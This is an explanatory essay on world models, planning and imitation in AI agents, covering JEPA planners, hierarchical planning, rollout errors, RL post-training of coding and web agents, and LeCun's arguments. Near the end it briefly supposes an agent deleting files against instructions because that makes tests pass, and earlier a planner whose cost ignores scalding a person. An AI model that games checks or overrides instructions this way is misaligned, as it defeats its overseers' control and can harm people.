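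$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

$Z$ is a batch of encoded images, each a list of 192 numbers, or a point in 192-dimensional space. SIGReg picks 1,024 random directions and projects every point onto each one, which gives one number per image and direction. For each direction, a standard statistical test measures how far those numbers are from a bell curve, and SIGReg averages the results into a penalty. A constant encoder maps every image to the same point, so its projections are far from a bell curve and the penalty is large. To lower the penalty, the encoder has to spread the images out. Because it must also keep them predictable, it tends to spread them by features that it can forecast.

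Maes and colleagues trained a 15-million-parameter model in this way, in a few hours on one graphics processor. They tested it on four simulated tasks. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, it beat both DINO-WM and PLDM, an earlier model that needs seven loss terms. It did worse than both on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms, possibly because such plain images don't vary enough to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve. The researchers also altered the recordings to test what the model had learned. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour, so the representation seems to track objects' positions more closely than their appearance.

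SIGReg prevents collapse to a constant, but the encoder can still discard information the planner needs. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), trained a model of this type on DROID, a collection of videos of robot arms in many different rooms. The room stays the same within each video, which makes it easy to predict, so the encoder kept the room and discarded the arm. Because the rooms differed between videos, the representations were still well spread and SIGReg did not penalise this. The resulting plans scored zero. They fixed the problem by adding a loss term that requires the model to infer from two successive representations what the robot did between them. A coffee robot could fail in the same way if its encoder represented the kitchen but left out the person in it.

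### LeCun's 2022 architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* combines these pieces into a design for a whole agent. It is a position paper, and LeCun acknowledges that other people had proposed almost all of its ideas before. The agent has these parts:

- Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state.
- The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts future states. Since the person may step back or stay put, the model takes an extra input, a latent variable, and each value of it yields a different future.
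- The cost module gives each state a score, $C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$. The designers fix $IC$, the intrinsic cost, and training cannot change it. (What they should put in it is a difficult question of its own.)
- The critic supplies $TC$, the trainable part of the cost, which estimates the intrinsic cost still to come.
- Short-term memory stores states together with their intrinsic costs. The critic learns from it by taking a past state and adjusting its estimate towards the cost that followed.
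- The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them by searching. It also contains a policy.
- The configurator prepares all the other parts for the task at hand. It might direct perception towards cups and people, change the weights of the terms in the cost, or set a subgoal.

The agent can act in two modes. In Mode-1, the policy chooses the action without using the world model. Mode-2 is model-predictive control, in which the actor revises a proposed sequence of actions until its predicted cost stops falling. LeCun gives the agent only one world model, so it can plan for only one task at a time, while several Mode-1 policies can run in parallel. He also suggests training those policies on the plans that Mode-2 finds. The 2022 design therefore contains both methods that LeCun presented as alternatives in his 2026 lecture.

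### From New York to Paris

Mode-2 planning is difficult when the goal is far away. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. If he planned it as muscle movements, with one command every millisecond, ten hours of travel would take 36 million commands, and he couldn't predict the effects of most of them before he left.

The proposed solution, hierarchical JEPA (H-JEPA), stacks several world models so that an "action" at a high level is a condition for the level below to satisfy. The top level plans with coarse states and long steps, and minimizes the distance to Paris. The first action in its plan is to get to an airport. The level below then minimizes the distance to the airport, and plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Further levels would turn "go down to the street" into standing up and walking to the door, and eventually into movements.

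Each level also has its own unknowns. On LeCun's slide, these include whether to fly from Newark or JFK and on which airline, and details such as traffic and whether to hail or call a taxi. The top level can ignore traffic because the trip will probably work out either way.

### What exists and what remains a sketch

LeCun's hierarchy was a blueprint, and *VJEPA* (2026) notes that it lacked a concrete training objective or learning algorithm. The first open question LeCun listed was whether anyone could build the hierarchy and train it from video.

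Two teams have since built versions of it. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) presented HWM, a two-level system that ran on a real robot arm. Both levels use the same representation, so the upper one takes longer steps but doesn't represent the world more abstractly. The system of Zhang and colleagues, from AMI Labs and several universities, followed in October and is closer to the blueprint. It has up to four levels, each with its own representation, all trained together. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to get through a maze. Without being instructed to, the higher levels kept information about the ant's position and lost information about its legs. This happened only in environments where some things change much faster than others. In the two simulated tasks of moving objects, the levels hardly differed in what they kept.

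Researchers have therefore built perception, the world model, the actor's search and a basic hierarchy, mostly in simulation. They have also built critics, in TD-MPC2 and in work on value-guided JEPA planning that *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) reviews.

The rest is much less developed. LeWorldModel and the system of Zhang and colleagues have no intrinsic cost in LeCun's sense. A user gives them a picture of the desired outcome, and the cost is the distance between the representation of that picture and the predicted final state. This cost doesn't depend on what happens along the way, so a plan that scalds someone before delivering the coffee scores as well as a safe delivery if both end in the same predicted state.

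Both systems also predict a single future for each plan, with no latent variable for the alternatives. The coffee robot's 0.30 depends on a model that can represent both the person stepping back and the person staying put. *VJEPA* is one attempt at such a model, which predicts a probability distribution.

The configurator is the least developed part. LeCun called it the "most mysterious" module and left open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals. Hierarchical planners partly solve this problem, since each level derives subgoals for the next, but they don't provide a way to turn a request such as "make the guests comfortable" into a cost function.

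### Errors that grow with the rollout

A rollout is the chain of predictions for one candidate plan. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and each step multiplies any error already present by $k$. After $T$ steps the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{T-1})$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1 centimetre and $T = 20$, this comes to 20 centimetres if $k = 1$, 57 if $k = 1.1$ and 187 if $k = 1.2$. If $k = 0.9$, old errors fade and the result stays below 9 centimetres. A robot can steer around a table with an error of 9 centimetres, but not with one of 187.

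Planners thus have their own version of the compounding errors that affect imitators. Model-predictive control limits these errors by replanning from each new observation. This doesn't help if the model is wrong about the robot's current situation.

*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) shows this growth in long rollouts from a model built like LeWorldModel. Several had drifted noticeably by step 50, and by step 100 all three examples from one set of long manipulation tasks were badly corrupted. A different training method produced cleaner rollouts, though this comparison is based on six examples that the researchers judged by eye.

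A small one-step error doesn't guarantee good plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on the two-room task, compared three trained versions whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better at short distances. At the longer distance, the two most accurate versions did worse than an agent that moved at random, and the most accurate was the worst of the three. These results come from a single simple task.

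One remedy is to train the model on its own predictions, so that it learns to cope with slightly wrong inputs. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* trained a model this way for five steps at a time, and the model could still distinguish an expert's actions from altered versions of them over a thirty-step rollout. In the same study, looking far enough ahead to reach the goal improved success more than replanning did, even with the same amount of computation. This goes against the usual advice to look a short way ahead and replan often, and suggests that the advice partly reflects poorly trained models. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) tries to stop errors from passing from one prediction to the next by predicting future states in parallel. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several such methods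 help, but none eliminates the problem.

### Too many plans

If the coffee robot can turn left, turn right or go forward at each step, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, plans of twenty steps. If it is also uncertain which of two ways the world will respond at each step, each plan has about a million possible futures. Planners check only some of these possibilities, and the more plans there are, the more likely a search is to miss the good ones.

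Hierarchy helps most here. With four legs of five steps, each leg has $3^5 = 243$ possible plans, so searching the legs one after another means checking 972 plans, plus a short search for the subgoals. This reduction in search depends on good subgoals. If the upper level picks a subgoal that the lower level can't reach, more searching at the lower level won't help.

On Push-T, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* found that a single-level planner's success fell from 84% to 17% as the goal moved from 25 to 75 steps away. A two-level planner's success fell only from 89% to 61%, and at the middle distance it could match or beat the single-level planner with a third of the computation. In the ant maze, Zhang and colleagues raised success from 18% with one level to 73% with three, but adding a fourth lowered it to 63%.

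They also investigated why the single-level planner did so badly. In its representation, nearly all places far from the goal were equally distant from it, so gradient descent had no slope to follow. In the higher levels' representations, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors. But searching on one level with this better distance measure succeeded at most 31% of the time, so the ant also needed the subgoals.

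Models with more levels also need longer training recordings. The Push-T recordings are short, so a three-level model could use only 58% of the training steps available to a single-level one. The three-level model planned poorly however much computation it had. On the DROID videos, adding a second level brought the planned paths closer to those of the human operators, but the researchers compared the paths only on a computer and have not yet tested them on a robot.

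### Thinking time

A policy chooses an action with one pass through a network. At the top of the ranges in *WARP-JEPA*, a gradient planner refines 800 sequences 90 times each, for a total of 72,000 rollouts for one level of one plan. Model-predictive control then discards most of that plan before replanning.

Smaller representations reduce the computation needed for each rollout. LeWorldModel uses about 200 times fewer pieces of data than DINO-WM to represent an image, so it can plan up to 48 times faster and finish a plan in under a second. That is fast enough for pushing blocks, but a coffee robot moving at a metre per second would travel most of a metre in that time, and a person behind it could turn around before the plan was finished.

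*WARP-JEPA* drops the repeated refinement entirely. A trained network generates a set of plans in one pass, keeping them close to the behaviour in its training data, and the planner picks the best one. Planning is faster because most of the search happens during training, but the planner can consider only the kinds of plan that the network has learned to generate.

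## Systems that mix imitation, search and prediction

A planner that gets its candidate plans from a network trained on recorded behaviour, as in *WARP-JEPA*, is partly an imitator. Many current systems are mixtures of this kind, and a single label hides how they work. Three tests help to place them:

- Training: did the system learn from the actions people took, or from the results of actions?
- Comparison: when it chooses an action, does it predict the outcomes of several candidates and compare them?
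- Objective: can a person read what the system is aiming for, and change its behaviour by editing that?

The table applies these tests to six systems, two of which are new here. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built WebDreamer, an agent that browses the web, for *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*

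| System | Learned from | Compares predicted outcomes when it acts | Objective that a person can read and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that copies volunteers | Human actions | No | None |
| LeWorldModel's planner | Recorded results of actions | Yes, several steps ahead | Partly: a picture of the goal |
| MuZero | Results of its own games | Yes, by tree search | Only during training: the game's score |
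| Chess network of Ruoss and colleagues | A chess engine's evaluations | Scores every legal move, but predicts no positions | None |
| WebDreamer | Mostly human text | Yes, usually one action ahead | The user's request, in words |
| Language-model agent of 2026 | Human text, then checked outcomes | Sometimes, in its written reasoning | The user's request, but not what training rewarded |

Even in systems that plan, the objective can be hard to interpret or change. A user can change LeWorldModel's next plan by giving its planner a different goal image, but the planner scores plans by the distance between two lists of 192 numbers that nobody can interpret. MuZero's search relies on learned estimates of who is winning, so a user would have to retrain it to make it play for a draw.

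### A policy trained to copy a planner

Stockfish 16 is a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds on every legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The program plays by using the network to score each legal move once and choosing the move with the highest score.

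The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, using tree search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the network's training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

This network passes the comparison test only if the test is read loosely, because it compares the predicted chances of winning after every move but never predicts the next position. Two variants are easier to classify. One learned only to name Stockfish's best move, which is behaviour cloning. The other learned to score positions, so the program uses the rules of chess to work out the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. This is planning one step ahead with a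 perfect model. In small versions of all three, the cloned network solved 65.7% of puzzles, the position scorer 77.5% and the original network, which scores moves, 83.3%. Most of the move scorer's lead came from having more data, since each position provides one best move but about thirty move scores.

Copying Stockfish did not reproduce its full strength. The network's rating against other programs was 2299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713. Because the network's input is only the current position, it can't detect that a game is heading for a draw by repetition. It also has trouble finishing games it is winning easily. A checkmate in three moves and one in five both score close to 100%, so it may start one and then switch to another, and sometimes it fails to win. To fix this, Stockfish chose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%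 and Stockfish agreed, so the grandmaster-level program occasionally relied on a planner.

Search also makes already strong networks much stronger. In a tournament run by researchers, the engine Leela Chess Zero was rated 2292 using only its policy network and 2858 with tree search. AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 to 2470.

LeCun's 2022 design, in which the Mode-1 policy learns from the plans that Mode-2 finds, copies a planner on purpose. In slides from April 2022, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, he calls this "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". If the planned actions are $a_t^*$, training adjusts the policy to reduce

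$$\sum_t D(\pi(s_t), a_t^*)$$

where $D$ measures how far the policy's action is from the planned one. The agent can also use the trained policy's output as a first guess for the planner to improve.

Compiling a planner into a policy saves time, but the agent no longer has an objective that people can edit. If the coffee robot's makers raise the penalty for touching a person, a planner applies the new penalty the next time it plans. A compiled policy keeps using the routes that were best under the old penalty until somebody reruns the planner and retrains the policy on the results.

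### How developers train a language-model agent

Code World Model (CWM) makes a good worked example because its makers published the recipe in detail. It is a 32-billion-parameter language model for programming, which Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) described in *CWM*. Training had four stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token of text and code.
2. In mid-training, it learned from recordings of programs running and of software agents at work.
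3. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated selected examples of good answers and solutions.
4. In reinforcement learning, it attempted software, programming-contest and mathematics problems, and a computer checked the results. In the contest and mathematics problems, a correct solution earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1.

The first three stages use the imitation loss, but not all the demonstrations came from people. Some came from earlier versions of the model that had learned by trial and error. Before the final fine-tuning, Meta's team trained a version of the model by reinforcement learning on real software bugs, kept its best successful attempts, and fine-tuned the original model on them. Over three rounds of this process, the fine-tuned model's success on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. The final stage was also mixed, because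 a third of its training data was for ordinary imitation, which helped the model keep what it had learned.

In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight. Training makes each attempt more or less probable according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model thus learns least from the problems that are furthest beyond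 it. Meta's team got around this by showing the model the hidden test for such problems, which raised its success on them from zero to about 30%, and removing the hint later in training.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether this last stage teaches a model anything new or only makes it use its existing abilities more reliably. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 25%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

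In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more once both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. The original models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, so they could already produce those solutions before the training. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions widened the range of problems it could solve.

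Later results on single-answer problems are mostly consistent with this. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often after finishing. Problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, by sampling more answers or reading the working, and just 3.5% of those successes held up.

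In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual words responsible for a model's improvement after reinforcement learning. They had the original model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Reinforcement learning had raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and replacing about 4% of the original model's tokens recovered 90.5% of that gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of it. The 4% figure understates the change, though, because each substituted token affects everything the model writes next. The substitutions nearly doubled the length of the solutions.

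Reinforcement learning can help a model solve more problems when another source supplies a first success. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write out solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve. They fine-tuned each model on these solutions, ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Imitation introduced new methods, which reinforcement learning then made reliable. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

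The evidence is more favourable for agents that act over many turns, which Yue and colleagues did not test. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions that need two searches, where the first result determines what to search for next. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the original model solved 77 and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A third version, trained to imitate expert searches on the same practice questions, solved 73. The gain over the original model is weak evidence because reinforcement learning added five questions and lost one, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, since the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine of the ten questions that only one of the two trained models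 could solve.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for trained agents, which stayed ahead of the original models on four kinds of task as the number of attempts grew. Yet they were no better at choosing single steps, taking the better next step in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a game of crossing a frozen lake. They were better at recovering from mistakes, which the cloned Mario player stuck against its obstacle could not do. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained agent took the better next step about two times in three, and from there it completed 38.5% of programming tasks, against 22.9% for the original model.

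When a task has many steps, it is hard to separate improving an old ability from gaining a new one. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right with probability 0.7. It completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so even with 256 attempts it has less than a one in five chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises the probability to 0.95 per step, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Completing the task is then in practice a new ability, even though the model could already do each step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning on simple skills can build combinations the original model did not produce. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) supports this with results from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models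 solved larger puzzles than they had practised on and used solution structures they had not met in training.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rough consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. These results fit that view, but the experiments mostly used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show how much a leading company's largest training run adds.

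Even pure sharpening moves a model away from imitation. If people solve a problem a certain way one time in a hundred, a good imitator uses that method equally often. After training on outcomes, a model may use it half the time because it passes the check. Every step may still come from human text, but the model's choice of method no longer reflects what a person would probably do.

### Language models as their own world models

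Web agents have a practical reason to predict before acting, since they can't take back an order they have submitted. WebDreamer, the system that Gu and colleagues built, handles this by asking a language model to imagine the result of each action first. At every step it does the following:

1. The language model proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
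3. It rates each imagined result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if it would be wrong. The agent averages several such ratings.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest average, reads the real page and starts again.

In one example, an agent shopping for a disk could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. Clicking "Electronics" got the highest score, 0.8, so the agent did that. This is model-predictive control with the language model as both the world model $f$ and the cost $C$.

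The researchers compared WebDreamer, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an agent that chose its actions directly:

| Test | Tasks | Direct agent | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% |

These success rates come from a 2024 model, so the difference between the two agents matters more than the rates themselves. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks. On VisualWebArena, whose websites are copies that researchers can reset, an agent that tried actions on the sites themselves and backtracked did slightly better than WebDreamer, at 26.2%. But it took about ten times as long as the direct agent, while WebDreamer took two to three times as long.

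Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the predicted pages and had the model rate the proposed actions directly. But predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one. In the longer simulations, the model tended to simulate clicks on things that its own predicted page did not contain, so every plan began to look promising.

Gu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Dreamer-7B, only to predict changes to web pages. Its 3.1 million examples came from a program that clicked and typed more or less at random, with no human demonstrations. Inside WebDreamer, it nearly matched GPT-4o on the two tests with live websites, scoring 35.0% and 24.0%.

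CWM uses the same network to choose actions and to predict their results. For mid-training, Meta's team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the value of every local variable before and after each line. Each line of code is an action and the new values are the next state, so the model learned what code does as well as what it looks like. The team also collected 3 million recordings of software agents fixing bugs, and trained the model to predict both the agents' commands and about half of the computer's output. They kept the failed attempts, which a world model can also learn from.

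A single loss can train both abilities. Zhu's introduction to world models explains this by splitting the probability of an action and its result into two factors:

$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far and $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes next. The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. A language model trained to predict the next token in whole recordings, including actions and replies, therefore learns both a policy and a world model. World-action models apply the same idea to robots.

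CWM scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified when it could generate several candidate fixes and submit the one it ranked best. That is a strong result for its size, but we can't tell from the score alone how much the recordings of running code contributed. Zhu cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences and still be unreliable about unfamiliar actions or over long stretches. Among newer systems, Zhu lists WebEvolver and WebWorld, which also use a separate model to simulate the web, and Reinforcement World Model Learning, which uses rewards to make a language model's predictions more accurate.

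### Whether written reasoning counts as planning

A language-model agent can write "if I delete this file, the tests will fail, so I'll rename it instead" before it acts. This reasoning counts as planning, in the sense used here, only if the agent considers at least two actions, predicts what each would lead to, and chooses based on those predictions. The text shows whether the first two conditions hold, but testing the third takes an experiment, because the agent could settle on an action first and write the comparison afterwards.

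WebDreamer meets all three conditions, but only because ordinary software makes the language model follow the procedure. Without that software, a model may do only part of it. In one example from Meta's team, CWM wrote a program, predicted its output for some test inputs, and compared the predictions with the real output. CWM was predicting consequences to check one solution, not to choose between several.

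The style of the reasoning is a poor guide to how much a model deliberates. In the experiment on substituted tokens, the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution and the original model 0.3 times, which makes the trained model look more reflective. But when Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to insert such words into the original model's writing, they did not get the same benefit. Yang found that reinforcement learning halved the number of words like "wait" and "actually" in another model's work. That model's accuracy did not change on problems it finished both before and after training, so at least some of the apparent deliberation was just hesitation.

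Behaviour gives better evidence of whether an agent has learned to look further ahead. If it has, it should choose better moves from the start and benefit most when it has few moves to spare. But Zhu and colleagues found that their trained agents' advantage appeared late in a task and after mistakes, and that it shrank or vanished when the researchers limited the number of turns. So these agents seem to have improved mainly by reacting to results, and much less by foreseeing them. That doesn't rule out planning, since the original model may already have done some, and the detailed tests of single steps used a model with only 4 billion parameters.

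A network can also represent a situation internally. Zhu cites Othello-GPT, a language model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, as evidence that learning to predict the next move can produce an internal representation of the game. To plan, the network would also have to represent boards that could follow and use them to choose its move. Ruoss and colleagues wondered whether their chess network might carry out something like a search across its layers. Networks with 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles, while networks with two layers and the same number of parameters solved 54.7%. This result is compatible with a hidden search, but extra layers could also help in other ways.

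### What "imitation-based" can mean

The term can fairly describe where a language model's abilities come from. Yang found that reinforcement learning rarely enables a model to solve problems that the original model could not. This supports Byrnes's view that language models owe most of their abilities to human text, at least for the small models in the study. The term fits less well for long tasks, because reinforcement learning can train a model to complete them by combining steps that the original model almost never carried out in sequence.

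"Imitation-based" is a misleading description of how current agents choose actions, because training on checked outcomes favours whatever passes the check, whether or not a person would do it. An agent described this way may still be able to predict the consequences of its actions. GPT-4o had no special training for WebDreamer, yet its predictions about web pages improved the agent's choices. LeCun's phrase "no way to imagine the effect of actions" is therefore too strong for language models, although it does fit a robot policy that outputs only movements.

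LeCun's contrast is more accurate about the objective. A user can read and edit the request they give a language-model agent, but the request only partly determines the agent's behaviour. Training has also rewarded the agent for passing tests, and the resulting preference is spread across billions of parameters, so nobody can edit it as they would a line of text. An engineer can add "never delete files" to the instructions, but if deleting a file would make the tests pass, whether the agent obeys depends on what it learned in training.

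## The argument that capable agents must plan

LeCun's complaint that action predictors can't imagine the effects of their actions belongs to a longer argument for building planners. He makes its points in different places, but together they come to four premises:

1. Acting well in new situations requires predicting the consequences of actions.
2. Training on human behaviour does not supply that ability.
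3. A machine can learn a good enough world model from sensory data.
4. Searching over that model is affordable.

Premises 1 and 2 are meant to show that imitators will hit a limit, and premises 3 and 4 are meant to show that planners can get past it.

### Premise 1: acting well requires prediction

A coffee robot in a kitchen unlike any in its recordings has no demonstrated action to copy. It needs another way to tell good actions from bad ones, and the obvious way is to predict their consequences. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun told Gamble that he doesn't understand how people can think of building agents without this ability.

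*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough variety of goals that take many steps, an outsider can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. The agent must therefore contain that information, even if nobody gave it a world model. For such agents, the theorem rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 claim that an agent can keep sensing and reacting without representing anything, because the world is its own best model.

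In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a kitchen door sticks, so that it opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. A robot must press one of two buttons and then push the door twenty times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. With $k = 5$, the right button is better, with a 58% chance of success. With $k = 6$, the left button is better, at 61%. A capable robot therefore switches buttons between 5 and 6, and the experimenter can estimate the door's odds from that switch, since 6 out of 20 is 30%. By repeating this for every action in every state, the experimenter recovers the odds of every outcome, which amounts to a world model.

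Real agents make mistakes, so the estimate has an error, which the theorem limits to

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $p$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat p$ is the estimate. The agent can handle goals with up to $n$ subgoals in a row, and it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. For the sticky door, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ that can handle 11 subgoals gives an estimate within 0.22 of the truth. If it can handle 101, the estimate is within 0.07. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one gives an estimate within 0.09 at 101 subgoals. An agent that can handle long goals must therefore have an accurate model of its environment, even if it often fails at them. Richens and colleagues proved that no such model can be recovered from agents that only pursue goals one step ahead.

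The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules and no dead ends. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two assumptions, provided that the agent succeeds more than half as often as the best possible one. But in the version for partly hidden environments, the goals still refer to the hidden states, so the agent can reach a goal without knowing it. The goals also have no deadline, so after the first move an agent can do as well as possible by acting at random. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking too long.

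Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to compare actions before choosing, as Richens and colleagues point out. The chess network that learned from Stockfish plays at grandmaster level on Lichess without predicting any positions. So premise 1 is well supported as a claim about what a versatile agent must know, but much less so as a claim about what it must do each time it acts. Richens and colleagues still offer a practical reason to build planners. If an agent has to learn a model of the world anyway, its designers may as well build the model explicitly, so that they can inspect it and plan with it.

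The theorem also covers new goals in a familiar environment, whereas premise 1 is about new situations. This gap doesn't weaken the premise, because coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. A more practical problem is that the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error limit for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and 101 subgoals is about 0.005, five times the probability. A highly capable agent could therefore still not know that a cup's handle sometimes snaps off.

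### Premise 2: human behaviour does not teach prediction

The theorem holds however the agent learned, which is a problem for premise 2. If a language-model agent can reach varied goals over many steps, it must contain a world model, even if it learned everything from human text. To show that an agent lacks a world model, it is therefore not enough to point out that it learned by imitation; one has to show that it fails at such goals. The theorem also doesn't show that current agents have good world models, since it applies only to agents that succeed reliably on a whole family of goals, and that is hard to establish outside a toy environment.

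LeCun's best-known argument for premise 2 compares the amount of data a language model and a child receive. According to LeCun's slides, a language model trains on about $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens of 3 bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. A person reading for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read them. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte per second, the child has received about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes through its eyes. LeCun concludes that the child has seen more data than the model.

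The arithmetic is fine as a rough estimate, but the child's lead in data is small. If developers added a third more text, the language model would be ahead, but that would not show that it understood kitchens. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what the eye receives is nearly the same as what it received a moment earlier, while text is much less repetitive. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to plan and reason.

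LeCun's slides include V-JEPA 2, a model he helped develop at Meta, which trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as the four-year-old has been awake. Yet he says in the same lecture that robots don't come close to the abilities of a cat, so something other than the volume of visual data must matter. One possible factor is that children act on what they see. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that systems that learn only by observing struggle to tell correlation from causation.

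The comparison shows that text is not the only huge source of data, and children learn a lot that nobody writes down. That is a good reason to train on video as well, but it doesn't show what a model can or can't learn from text.

### Silver and Sutton's case against human data

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that it can't go far beyond what people already know. An agent trained on human thought from 300 years ago, they say, would reason about physics in Newton's terms, and further study of the same people would not lead it to quantum mechanics. Humans reached that theory by forming hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think agents must do the same.

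Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also object to training on human ratings, because people who judge an idea before anyone has tried it can't reward it if they don't see its value. They would rather base rewards on measured results, such as a student's exam scores or a user's resting heart rate.

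Silver and Sutton's objection supports a weaker claim than premise 2. An agent could predict consequences as well as a competent person does and still be stuck at the limit they describe. The objection also applies mainly to pure imitation, but developers now also train language models on checked outcomes.

Silver and Sutton disagree with LeCun about where an agent's skill should come from. LeCun wants an agent to learn how the world works mostly by watching, then search for a good plan when it has to act, and use reinforcement learning only for corrections. Silver and Sutton think an agent should gain skill mainly from its own trials, throughout its life.

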